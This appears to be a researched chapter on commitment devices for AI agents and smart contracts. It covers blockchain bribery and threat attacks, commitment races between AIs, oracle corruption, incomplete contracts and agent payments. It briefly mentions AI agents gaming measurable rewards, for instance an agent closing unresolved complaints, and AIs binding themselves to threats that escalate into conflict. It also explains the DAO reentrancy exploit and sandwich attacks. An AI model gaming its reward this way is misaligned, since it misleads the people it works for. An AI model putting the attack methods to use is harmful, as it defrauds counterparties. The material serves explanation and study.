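Threats can also unite buyers against a seller. Space in an Ethereum block is limited, so users offer tips, and the operator who produces the block normally picks the transactions with the highest tips. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach show how one user could deprive the operator of nearly all the income from tips.

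Suppose three agents want the two remaining places in a block. A place is worth $10 to the first, $8 to the second and $6 to the third, and they know each other's values. Normally the top two each tip $6.01, just enough to outbid the third. But the $10 agent can deploy a contract that tips 2 cents if both of the others commit to tipping 1 cent each, and $6.01 otherwise. If they agree, the $10 agent is sure of a place and the others have an equal chance of getting the last one.

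| | Average gain in the normal auction | Average gain under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| $10 agent | $3.99 | $9.98 |
| $8 agent | $1.99 | about $4.00 |
| $6 agent | $0 | about $3.00 |
| Block producer | $12.02 | $0.03 |

The $8 agent agrees because a 50% chance at $8 is better than a certain gain of $1.99. If the lowest value were $3 instead of $6, the $8 agent would gain $4.99 in the normal auction and would refuse. The attack therefore requires values that are fairly close together. In larger auctions, the leader can also promise places to a few agents with unusually high values. If values are uniformly distributed, the attack almost always works in large auctions where bidders outnumber places by less than 53%.

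This threat is much safer to make than the one in the coin game, because if the other agents ignore it, the leader bids as it would have anyway.

### Whether these attacks are practical

Landis and Schwartzbach, in *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, don't think anyone can use these attacks yet. If they could, someone probably would have already, because the attacks would be so profitable. An Ethereum contract can't make a transaction's tip depend on what another contract does, because the user sets the tip in advance. It is also hard for one contract to find out whether another exists, and impossible in general to work out what it will do, although checking for an exact hash could get round this. A threat also fails if the other agents don't know about it.

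Ethereum upgrades in March 2024 and May 2025 have since made some related attacks easier by letting contracts check facts about how the network agrees on blocks and verify thousands of signatures cheaply. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to build three bribery contracts. One pays validators, the operators who produce and vote on blocks, to vote for a rival version of the latest blocks. It pays only when it receives their signed votes, so neither side has to trust the other.

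Replacing a block this way would cost less than $334 in bribes, because each validator gives up only a tiny reward. However, the briber must be scheduled to produce two blocks in a row. By the paper's formula, a briber with almost no stake would also need about 53% of validators to be willing to take bribes. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues published their code and measured what it costs to run, but this doesn't show that anyone has used it on the live network.

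Block producers can threaten voters as well as bribe them. In *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*, Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024) describe one such threat. Voters earn part of their reward only if the next block includes their vote. The next producer announces that it will leave out votes for the current block, so that voters support the previous one instead. It can then replace the current block and take the profitable transactions in it. The researchers estimate that this would earn the producer an extra €170, or 56% more than the usual block reward.

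Leaving out votes costs the producer money, so the threat would normally not be credible. The producer can make it credible by posting collateral that a contract destroys if the producer includes those votes. The producer may not need new money for this, because "restaking" services let validators use their existing network deposit as collateral elsewhere.

The voters could defeat this attack if they all refused to obey. None of them would lose anything by refusing, because obeying pays only if the attack succeeds. But a producer that is also due to produce a later block can threaten to leave out the refusers' votes there too. Each voter has a 1 in 32 chance of voting just before that later block, so obeying is worth at least 1/32 of a reward, which makes it the best choice whatever the others do. Sarenche and colleagues propose letting the next group of voters, instead of a single producer,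 decide which votes arrived on time. This would make blocks about 14% larger.

None of these results demonstrates the auction attack. The upgrades that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues describe don't let a contract choose its tip after reading a rival's contract. But an agent might not need that, because contracts can now check data from recent blocks, so the agent could post a bond that it forfeits if its tip breaks the rule it announced. The attack therefore looks easier to attempt than when Landis and Schwartzbach first described it.

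### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, both sides may rush into incompatible commitments, like the crossed letters in Schelling's example. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that want the same resource, each able to lock its successor into demanding 60% of it. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict.

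Suppose the resource is worth 100, the AIs split it equally if neither commits, and they destroy it if both do.

| | Column AI waits | Column AI commits |
|---|---|---|
| Row AI waits | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Row AI commits | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If the AIs can't see each other's choice, in one equilibrium each commits 20% of the time, so they clash in 4% of cases and average 48 each. If they could lock in demands for 90% instead, each would commit 80% of the time, they would clash in 64% of cases, and their average would fall to 18.

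Kokotajlo (2019) describes this danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. An agent that considers only future consequences will make threats, and give in to other agents' threats, whenever it benefits from doing so. It therefore wants others to learn of its commitments before it learns of theirs. The order in which they learn of commitments matters more than when the commitments were made, since an agent that can predict a rival's commitment is as exposed as one that has read it. This puts agents under pressure to commit before they have thought carefully.

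In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs bind themselves to punish bullies, meaning anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

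Kokotajlo gives three reasons why AIs might get into such fights even though people rarely do: an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person by altering its own code, it could find it easier to convince others that it had, and it might care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds several common arguments for this unconvincing.

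### Refusing threats and committing conditionally

One remedy is a policy of ignoring threats. In the coin game, this works if the threatener learns of the policy in time and responds to it. But the threatener can also adopt a policy of making threats regardless of the holder's policy. If both agents keep to their policies, the machine goes off. The agents may also disagree about what counts as a threat. The agent demanding $900 of the shared $1,000 could say that it was only bargaining hard.

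A softer policy is to accept an unfair demand sometimes, but too rarely for the demand to be profitable. If the other agent considers $500 fair, it could accept the $900 demand 55% of the time. The demanding agent would then average $495, so it would do better to ask for $500. The other agent could accept a milder demand of $600 up to 83% of the time, so a small disagreement about fairness would usually still end in a deal. However, this policy can't influence an agent that has already bound itself to demand $900. Against such an agent, the policy earns an average of $55, while giving in would earn $100.

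*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, first argued that an AI could escape a commitment race by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is only that the solution might keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

The agents could also agree that no demand is binding for the first hour, so that they can withdraw conflicting demands. But each would want the other to withdraw, which could start a new race.

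Conditional commitments avoid some of these problems. An agent can commit to demanding 60% unless its rival has already committed to an incompatible demand. This prevents a clash if each agent can check the other's commitment before its own takes effect, but it still rewards whoever commits first.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's safe Pareto improvements, mentioned earlier, reduce the damage when demands clash. Suppose a clash would destroy the resource and start a fight that lowered each AI's payoff by 30. The AIs could agree in advance to skip the fight, so that each ended up with 0 instead of −30. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* argues that such agreements can help everyone without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. But the AIs, or the people in charge of them, might make incompatible commitments before reaching such an agreement.

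The agents must also keep bargaining as if the fight were still possible. If they know that a clash will do less harm, they may commit more often. In the game above, each AI commits 12.5% of the time if a clash leads to a fight and 20% if it doesn't. Making a clash less harmful therefore lowers each AI's average payoff slightly, from 48.75 to 48.

*Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. Renegotiation can guarantee each player its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, but no more. Here, those outcomes include one side taking the whole resource, so an AI could be sure of avoiding the fight but not of getting a share.

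### Who decides which commitment came first

The coin game treats the order of the contracts as given, but on a blockchain the block producer chooses it. Suppose both agents with the shared account try to lock in a demand for $900, using contracts that take effect only if no rival demand is already in place. Whoever goes first gets $900 and the other gets $100. Each would therefore pay up to $800 to go first, and the producer could collect most of that money.

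This is one form of maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available to whoever decides which transactions go into a block and in what order. Sun and colleagues point out that research on cooperative AI often assumes a trusted party that enforces agreements and has no interest of its own. But block producers can insert their own transactions ahead of others' and simulate the results as often as they like to find the most profitable move.

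*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes a common example, the sandwich attack. Suppose an agent wants to buy 100 tokens at about $1.00 each on an automated exchange. The price may move before the trade goes through, so the agent agrees to pay up to $1.02 per token. An attacker that sees this limit buys tokens first, which pushes the price up to $1.02. The agent then pays $102, and the attacker sells its tokens at the higher price. The agent loses $2, of which the attacker keeps only part after fees. Committing first hurts the agent here because the attacker can push the price all the way to the agent's limit.

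Block producers could extract far more if they could also commit themselves. Suppose a user values having a transaction included at $100 now and $90 one block later. The current producer can charge only about $10, because the next one might include the transaction for free. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the current producer could charge nearly the full $100 by committing to undercut any later producer that refused to charge even more. They did not consider this feasible in 2024.

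A producer may also profit by replacing a block that contains someone else's commitment. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues note that the bribes this requires are well below the MEV in a typical block. Ethereum takes about 12.8 minutes to finalize a block, so an agent that relies on a new bond before its block is final risks having the bond removed from the chain.

Agents and merchants can't solve this problem on their own. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of the x402 system for payments by AI agents, proposes defences for merchants, but none removes the profit from front-running (acting on a transaction before it takes effect).

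A hash can hide a sealed bid from the block producer, but it can't hide a threat or a conditional offer, because the other side has to read it. The agents could show each other their threats and offers privately, but a commitment that is not yet on the blockchain may not bind anyone.

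## What code cannot state or foresee

A commitment can reach the blockchain in time, withstand every threat and still bind an agent to the wrong thing. Suppose a restaurant's agent orders fish from a wholesaler's agent for delivery by noon on Friday. The restaurant locks the $1,000 price in a smart contract, and the wholesaler posts a $600 bond. If the fish arrives on time, the wholesaler gets the price and its bond back. Otherwise, the restaurant gets both.

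This contract can go wrong in four ways. It can't observe the loading dock, so it relies on the van's tracker, but the van might be empty. The agents want the fish to be fresh, but code can't express that, so they settle for a temperature reading. Neither agent thinks of a power cut, so the contract has no rule for one. The agent that wrote the code may also have entered the deadline as noon in London instead of New York, in which case a van that arrives at 11:00 New York time counts as four hours late.

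### Oracles and the price of a bribe

An oracle reports outside facts to a contract, so anyone who would gain from a false report has a reason to bribe it. The simplest oracle is a single reporter, such as the company that runs the van's tracker. If exposure would cost the company $50,000 in bonds and future business, and 80% of lies are exposed, then its expected loss from lying is $40,000, calculated as for a bond, and a larger bribe would make lying profitable.

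The reporter is safe to rely on only if all the contracts it could lie about at once are worth less in total than that price. A wholesaler with 50 orders like this one could collect $50,000 by having the reporter fake every delivery, which is more than the reporter's price, although no single order comes close to it.

Other oracles put the question to a vote. UMA, which settles bets on the prediction market Polymarket, lets holders of its token vote, and rewards or penalizes them according to the result. UMA acknowledges in its documentation that any oracle on a blockchain can be corrupted for a price. It takes this price to be the cost of buying 51% of the voting tokens, and considers the vote secure if that cost is more than the total profit an attacker could make from every contract that relies on it. All the tokens together must therefore be worth about twice that profit. If they are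 worth $100 million, the vote is secure as long as an attacker could make no more than about $50 million.

This estimate overstates the cost of an attack, because the attacker can sell the tokens again afterwards. If the attack lowers their price by 40%, the net cost is about $20 million. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, notes that a lower token price also makes the next attack cheaper. At the time, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result without buying any more tokens.

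Voters earn their reward by agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. This works as long as each voter expects the others to tell the truth. *SoK* warns that voters may stop answering truthfully if a large holder visibly backs a false answer, and cites a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US.

The same reward makes it possible to bribe voters without paying them. Suppose each voter gains $10 by siding with the majority and loses $10 otherwise. A briber deploys a contract that pays $25 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. If most others vote truthfully, a false vote earns $25 − $10 = $15 and a true one earns $10. If most others vote falsely, a false vote earns $10 and a true one loses $10. Each voter does better by voting falsely in both cases, so the false answer wins and the briber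 pays nothing. The briber must still lock up enough money to make the offer believable, and large holders may refuse the bribe because a scandal would lower the value of their tokens.

*Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021) describes Astraea, a voting system that uses randomness to resist manipulation. If voters receive questions at random, a briber can't know in advance whose votes to buy, but an open offer to all voters would still reach the ones who receive the question.

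Voting on every delivery would be slow, so UMA first uses an optimistic scheme, like those for checking a model's replies, in which an answer backed by a bond stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. That period lasts between two hours and two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If someone disputes the answer, the token holders vote on it, which takes another two to four days.

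*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs Polymarket's use of this system from blockchain records and counts 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, about 1%. The low rate could mean nearly all the answers were right, or that few people checked them. A challenge period saves time, but it doesn't raise the price of a bribe, because a dispute ends in the same vote.

### Terms that resist code

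Even a perfect oracle couldn't report whether the fish was fresh until the agents had agreed on what counts as fresh. Polymarket's questions are written in ordinary language, and their creators sometimes have to clarify them later. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications across about 185,000 questions. Most came after the question had gone to the oracle but before anyone had proposed an answer, so some traders may have bet before they knew the exact terms.

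Cryptographic records don't solve this problem. Stone (2026) explains in *ADRP*, a draft standard for disputes between agents, that a signed log can prove that an agent carried out certain steps, but not that the result satisfied the customer. Stone reports that about 40% of decentralized arbitration cases are disputes over ambiguous specifications. Stone's company would run the list of approved arbitrators, so it would benefit from a high figure. In the draft, Stone asks buyers to list machine-readable checks in advance and to mark anything that needs human review.

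An agent that rewards whatever it can measure may get worse work overall. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on economic research that explains why. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, a customer-service agent that earns $2 for every closed complaint has a reason to close complaints it hasn't resolved. A flat fee may get better work from both, although it gives them less reason to do the measurable part.

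### Why parties leave gaps

A complete contingent contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect several reasons why such contracts are practically impossible to write. The parties fail to imagine some events, and others aren't worth the effort of covering. If a port strike would disrupt one order in 10,000 and cost the two sides $2,000, a clause that avoids the loss is worth only 20 cents per order. This second reason matters less for AI agents than for people, because agents can draft a clause cheaply and reuse it in thousands of contracts.

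Other gaps arise because nobody could prove the relevant fact, such as whether the wholesaler's agent searched for the best catch. The parties may also leave a question open until they know more. Or one party may stay silent strategically, as when a wholesaler whose vans often break down avoids proposing a clause about breakdowns because the restaurant would ask why it wanted one.

Even a simple question can fail to cover a possible outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a Polymarket contract on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship that allowed only one winner. The organizers declared two, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi.

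### A power cut on Friday morning

The fish costs the wholesaler $700, including delivery, and is worth $1,400 to the restaurant. On Friday morning, a power cut shuts down the restaurant's refrigerators until the evening, so anything that arrives at noon will spoil. The wholesaler can't charge its electric vans either, and a diesel van would cost an extra $400. If the wholesaler doesn't deliver, it can sell the fish elsewhere for $700.

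The agents would do better to wait until Saturday. Keeping the fish cold overnight would cost the wholesaler $50, and the fish would still be worth $1,300 to the restaurant.

| What happens | Wholesaler's gain | Restaurant's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery on Friday | $300 | $400 |
| Power cut, delivery at noon by diesel van | −$100 | −$1,000 |
| Power cut, no delivery | −$600 | $600 |
| Power cut, delivery on Saturday at the same price | $250 | $300 |

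The contract checks only whether the van has arrived by noon. The wholesaler's agent loses $100 by delivering and $600 by not delivering, so it hires the diesel van and unloads fish that the restaurant can't keep. The code runs as both agents intended when they signed it. Compared with a day's delay, this outcome costs the wholesaler $350 and the restaurant $1,300.

If the contract accepts amendments that both agents sign, they can move the deadline once they agree on a price. The restaurant would pay up to $1,300 to avoid the noon delivery. The wholesaler can credibly threaten to deliver at noon, because that is its best move under the existing terms. If they split the gain from waiting equally, the restaurant pays an extra $475 and the wholesaler makes $725, more than twice its profit on a normal day. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an original contract sets the terms on which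 the parties bargain over a new one. Here, the deadline was supposed to protect the restaurant, but it gives the wholesaler most of its bargaining power.

### Who should decide what the contract leaves out

The wholesaler's windfall is a form of the hold-up problem that appeared in the equipment-trading experiment. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) explains how a gap in a contract can cause this problem between firms. A company builds a power plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the plant turns out to need low-ash coal, but the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A company that foresees this may instead build its plant at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport every year.

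Hart and the economist Sanford Grossman identified ownership with the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out, which they called the residual control right. If the plant buys the mine, it can order coal with less ash. But the mine's manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for better ways of running the mine, because the manager needs permission to try them and may have to share the gains with the owner. The right should therefore go to the side whose efforts matter more to the joint profit, counting only efforts that the contract can't specify.

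In the fish order, one such right is the right to move the deadline. If the restaurant had it, the fish would not have spoiled. But the restaurant could then postpone delivery whenever it expected a quiet Friday, and the wholesaler would have less reason to buy good fish in advance. If the wholesaler had the right, it could deliver late whenever a better customer called.

Control can also pass from one party to another when something measurable happens. Hart describes venture capital contracts in which investors gain control if a company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A smart contract could easily do the same based on a balance held on the blockchain, for example by giving a lender's agent control of a borrower's account once the balance drops below $10,000.

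People also fill gaps in contracts with unwritten rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed amount for every box carried across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Lawyers call such rules implied terms, and courts, employers and social customs help enforce them. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

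A robot told to carry boxes may find a vase in its path. Listing the right values in advance would not be enough to guide it, because the vase would hardly matter if the boxes held urgent medical supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to be able to consult outside norms as people do. Current language models can probably work out that nobody wants fish delivered to a warm refrigerator. But the smart contract controls the money, and its code has no implied terms.

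### Binding against flexibility

Anything that lets agents correct a bad contract may also let them escape a good one. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) illustrates this with a dispute that reached the US courts in 1901. Fishermen agreed to work a season in Alaska for $50 plus two cents per salmon. Once their employer had taken them there, they refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. The employer agreed but later contested the new deal, which the first court upheld and the appeal court rejected. The fishermen may have believed their nets were inadequate, or they may have exploited an employer that couldn't easily replace them, and judges often can't tell which.

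Economists have designed contracts that steer renegotiation, for example by fixing what happens if talks fail and letting one side make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. These designs work only if the parties can't abandon them. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, concluded that the freedom to cancel a contract and write a new one severely limits how the original contract can revise the terms of trade. Courts also tend not to enforce penalties that exceed the actual damage. Holden and Malani, who disclose consulting work for a blockchain start-up, argue that smart contracts could make these designs binding by automatically seizing the deposit of anyone who breaks the rules.

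Automatic penalties would help with hold-up, but only where the contract can detect the breach. Two agents that both gain from a private side deal have a strong incentive to hide it. The penalties would also make it harder to postpone the fish delivery, since the code can't distinguish a sensible change from an extorted one any better than a judge can.

How rigid a contract the agents should want depends partly on how often things go wrong. Suppose a power cut affects 2% of orders. A contract that nobody can change wastes $1,650 on each of those orders, or an average of $33 across all orders. A contract that the agents can change avoids this loss, but fear of hold-up may stop some customers from signing it. Since a normal order produces a joint gain of $700, the rigid contract is better only if flexibility would deter more than about 5% of customers.

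Agents have several ways to add flexibility, each with its own risk.

| Repair | How it helps in a power cut | What it reopens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent holds an upgrade key, which lets it change the code | The holder moves the deadline | The holder could also take the money |
| Both agents must approve changes | They postpone by agreement | Either can demand payment for its consent |
| An escape clause covers power cuts | The deadline moves automatically | The wholesaler can deliver late after a harmless power cut |
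| An arbitrator can change the outcome | The arbitrator excuses the delay | Either agent can contest a fair result or offer a bribe |

Narrow powers are safer than broad ones. For instance, the contract could let the restaurant move the deadline once, by no more than a day, without giving it any access to the money. The wholesaler would then know before signing what the worst outcome could be.

The agents could also agree that either of them may postpone delivery for a day by paying the other $100. In the power cut, the restaurant would pay and gain $200 instead of losing $1,000, while the wholesaler would gain $350. Neither agent would have had to foresee a power cut, and nobody would have to judge whether the delay was justified. But $100 may be too little on another day. If a delay would save the wholesaler $150 and cost the restaurant $500, the wholesaler would still pay the $100 and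 delay.

### Arbitration for agents

An arbitrator can deal with events nobody listed in advance if both sides can show what they agreed to. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of dispute resolution, launched a standard for this in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. The founding contributors include Google and IBM, according to the announcement, which Cejvan (2026) reproduces in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*.

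Under the Legal Context Protocol, which does not require a blockchain, a seller puts a small file at a standard address on its website, and the file links to the terms of sale. In the simplest version, the buyer's agent implicitly accepts the terms by going ahead with the purchase. Sellers can add a hash to prove which version of the terms applied, and can require the buyer's agent to sign the terms. For complex deals, the file can also name an arbitration service or connect to an escrow system.

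The protocol's hash preserves the terms but doesn't improve them, so a vague promise stays vague. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or determine whether an agent had authority to make a deal. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* page adds that resolving disputes afterwards is uneconomic for large numbers of small transactions. It suggests checking those deals before or around the time of payment, and using escrow where the amount at stake justifies holding the money.

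Arbitration also comes too late to save the fish. A ruling on Saturday can move money between the parties, but it can affect what happens on Friday only if the wholesaler's agent expects it. If the agent waits and the arbitrator excuses the delay, the wholesaler gains $250. If the arbitrator doesn't excuse it, the wholesaler loses the sale, its $600 bond and the $50 it spent on storage, although it can still sell the fish elsewhere. Delivering at noon costs the wholesaler $100, so waiting is better only if the chance of an excuse is above about 61%. The restaurant may not help, because once the deadline has passed, it gains $600 by insisting on the original terms and only $300 by accepting the fish.

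Stone's draft would send a $1,000 dispute to a panel of AI arbitrators, which would have four hours to rule. Larger disputes would go to people. If the AI arbitrators miss their deadline, one part of the draft would refund the buyer, while another recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel.

US law is also unsettled on how much of an arbitration AI may handle. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association uses AI to analyse documents and draft proposed settlements but leaves final decisions to people.

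A language model can also interpret a contract while the parties are carrying it out, applying words such as "fresh" and "reasonable" that ordinary code can't. However, agents in the board-game experiment did worse with contracts written in ordinary language than with contracts written in code. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* suggests using language models as a step between automatic checks and human arbitration, with people still deciding the truly ambiguous cases.

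The agents can test a fixed model's rulings before they sign, which they can't do with a human arbitrator. They could ask it about late vans, spoiled fish and port strikes, and rewrite any term that gave a bad result. This makes the contract more predictable, but a dishonest agent can use the same tests to find a loophole, like the translator that adjusts bad work until the model passes it. The agents also can't test events they haven't thought of, such as a power cut.

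### Mistakes in the code

The best-known faulty smart contract is the one that managed the DAO, an investment fund. In 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into the fund. Under its published terms, the code took priority over any plain-language explanation of it.

The flaw was in the order of a few instructions. Suppose an agent has $100 in a shared fund and asks to withdraw it. The faulty contract does the following:

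1. It checks that the agent's balance is $100.
2. It sends $100 to the agent's address.
3. It sets the agent's balance to zero.

If the address belongs to another smart contract, the payment in step 2 can trigger that contract's code, which can immediately request another withdrawal. The first withdrawal hasn't reached step 3, so the balance is still $100 and the fund pays again. The cycle can repeat many times before the balance changes. Swapping steps 2 and 3 prevents this, because the balance would already be zero when the second request arrived.

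The DAO's attacker used this method in June 2016. The fund's rules blocked withdrawal of the stolen $50 million for several weeks, which gave most of Ethereum's users time to switch to a version of the chain that returned it. A minority objected that this broke the promise of irreversible contracts and continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

Such a rescue is unlikely for an ordinary deal. The DAO held a substantial share of all ether, which is a much stronger reason to rewrite a blockchain than a restaurant's $1,000 loss.

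AI has since become very good at finding flaws in software. According to a podcast from the American Arbitration Association, Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to selected companies in 2026 because it could find flaws that leading security experts had missed, including some in 30-year-old systems. Smart contracts are convenient targets for such models because their code is usually short and public, they hold money, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of the blockchain. AI agents have already reproduced many past thefts on such copies and found new flaws in contracts that were in use.

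The same ability helps honest agents, which can use a model to check a contract for mistakes before putting money into it. The advantage shifts to attackers once the contract is running, especially if nobody can change it. A contract that locks money until 2030 has to withstand attacks by the models of 2030, although its authors could test it only with those of 2026. Contracts that run for a short time and hold small sums are therefore safer, as are standard templates that many people have examined. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it shows only that the code matches its specification, so it won't catch a mistake in the specification itself, such as a deadline wrongly given in London time.

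Some contracts include a pause key, which lets someone stop all payments while the parties investigate a suspected attack. A key that can stop payments but not redirect them is much less dangerous than an upgrade key. But a restaurant that held one could pause the contract at 11:59, before the contract recorded the delivery, and restart it after noon to claim the bond. To prevent this, the pause would also have to stop the clock on the deadline.

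## What binding costs, and how agents use it today

A commitment device is worth using only if it adds more to a deal than it costs. Let G be how much better off two agents are, in total, with the device than without it. Using it pays when

G > F + rST + V + N.

Here F is the transaction fees, S is the money locked up, r is the yearly cost of that money and T is the time in years. V is the cost of checking whether each side kept its promise, and N is the cost of negotiating the terms. If the agents would have cooperated anyway, perhaps to protect their reputations, G is close to zero and even a cheap device is a waste. An agent that bears most of the costs also needs enough of the gain to cover them, which the two agents can arrange through the price.

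### A $1,250 bond and a one-cent request

Suppose an agent posts a $1,250 bond, about what the hitchhiker needed, for a job that takes 30 days. At 5% a year, locking up the money costs $1,250 × 0.05 × 30/365, or about $5. If the job makes the two agents together $300 better off, that is less than 2% of their gain. At 30% a year, the cost would be about $31. A 1% chance of losing the bond to a mistaken ruling costs the agent $12.50 on average, more than locking up the money does at 5%.

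Suppose an agent buys a weather reading for 1 cent. The reading is worth 1.5 cents to the buyer and costs the seller half a cent to supply, so the joint gain is 1 cent. Locking up a cent for a minute costs almost nothing, but the fixed costs don't shrink with the size of the deal. A completed job under ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard, takes five blockchain transactions. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate network fees of about 0.1 to 0.3 cents for one payment on Base, a low-fee blockchain. Five transactions at that rate cost about 0.5 to 1.3 cents, so these fees alone can exceed the 1-cent gain.

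Other fixed costs are larger. Coinbase charges half a cent for each operation on its hosted wallets, such as signing a transaction, after 5,000 free operations a month, according to its *Pricing* page. A query to a language model may cost about 2 cents, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). The table assumes that the agents on the large job use 50 model queries to negotiate and pay an evaluator $20, while those on the small job use one query each and check nothing.

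| Cost | 30-day job with a $1,250 bond | One-cent request in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Network fees on Base | about 1 cent | about 1 cent |
| Five wallet operations | 2.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Locked money | $5.14 | almost nothing |
| Negotiation | $1.00 | 4 cents |
| Checking the result | $20.00 | nothing |
| Total | about $26 | about 7.5 cents |
| Joint gain | $300 | 1 cent |

If the joint gain is typically a fifth of the price, fixed costs of 7.5 cents rule out escrow for any deal under about 38 cents. Adding a proof of inference, which costs about 6 cents for a typical request, would nearly double that minimum. Using Ethereum's main network would raise it much further, because fees there are roughly 20 times those on Base.

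### Paying per request

Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 for purchases of about this size. The name comes from a web status code, 402 "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in 1997 for a payment system that nobody built. A purchase works as follows:

1. An agent requests a paid resource, such as a database query.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the tokens it accepts and the address to pay.
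3. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorization for the payment, usually in USDC, a token designed to be worth $1.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.
5. The server sends the resource and confirms the payment.

The buyer needs no account or subscription, as Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* points out.

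This is an ordinary purchase that commits neither side to any future conduct. The signature authorizes one payment, and the sample request in the x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes* sets a time limit of 60 seconds. Afterwards, the agent can buy elsewhere and the seller can raise its price. The payment also doesn't penalize a seller that takes the cent and returns a useless response. The buyer's main protection is that it has lost only a cent and can take later requests to another seller.

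Some versions do lock up money. Coinbase's *Authorize a payment session with x402* describes a hold on the payer's funds that the merchant collects later, like a hotel's hold on a credit card. The x402 Foundation's *Batch Settlement* describes an escrow for repeated purchases. For example, a buyer deposits $10 and signs a voucher with each one-cent request. Each voucher is for the running total, so the third is for 3 cents. The seller checks the vouchers without using the blockchain and later cashes only the latest one.

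The buyer can withdraw unspent money after a delay (one day in the documentation's example), so the seller has time to cash its last voucher first. The escrow commits the buyer to pay for requests it has already made, but not to make more. It also doesn't prevent the seller from returning bad data.

Batching makes this commitment cheap enough for one-cent deals. Coinbase charges 0.1 cents for each blockchain transaction it handles as a facilitator, after the first 1,000 each month. At that rate, settling 1,000 requests separately would cost $1, while settling them in a batch would cost 0.3 cents, for a deposit, a claim and a payout. But the software's default deposit covers only five requests, so a developer has to choose a larger one to get the full saving.

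The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, offers a similar arrangement. According to Dune's *Agentic Payments*, its sessions keep the money in escrow on a blockchain and meter the buyer's use elsewhere. Visa, which contributed to the protocol, reports in *Agentic payments from the ground up* that it handled about $25,000 across 115,000 transactions in the first few weeks after its launch in March 2026.

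### What 138 million payments show

Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that more than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The largest category was access to AI models, according to FintecDaily. But in June, Chainalysis found that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

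The number of payments is a poor measure of trade between agents. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced who had funded each paying wallet and where the money went next. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, and only 15% went to anyone outside the group.

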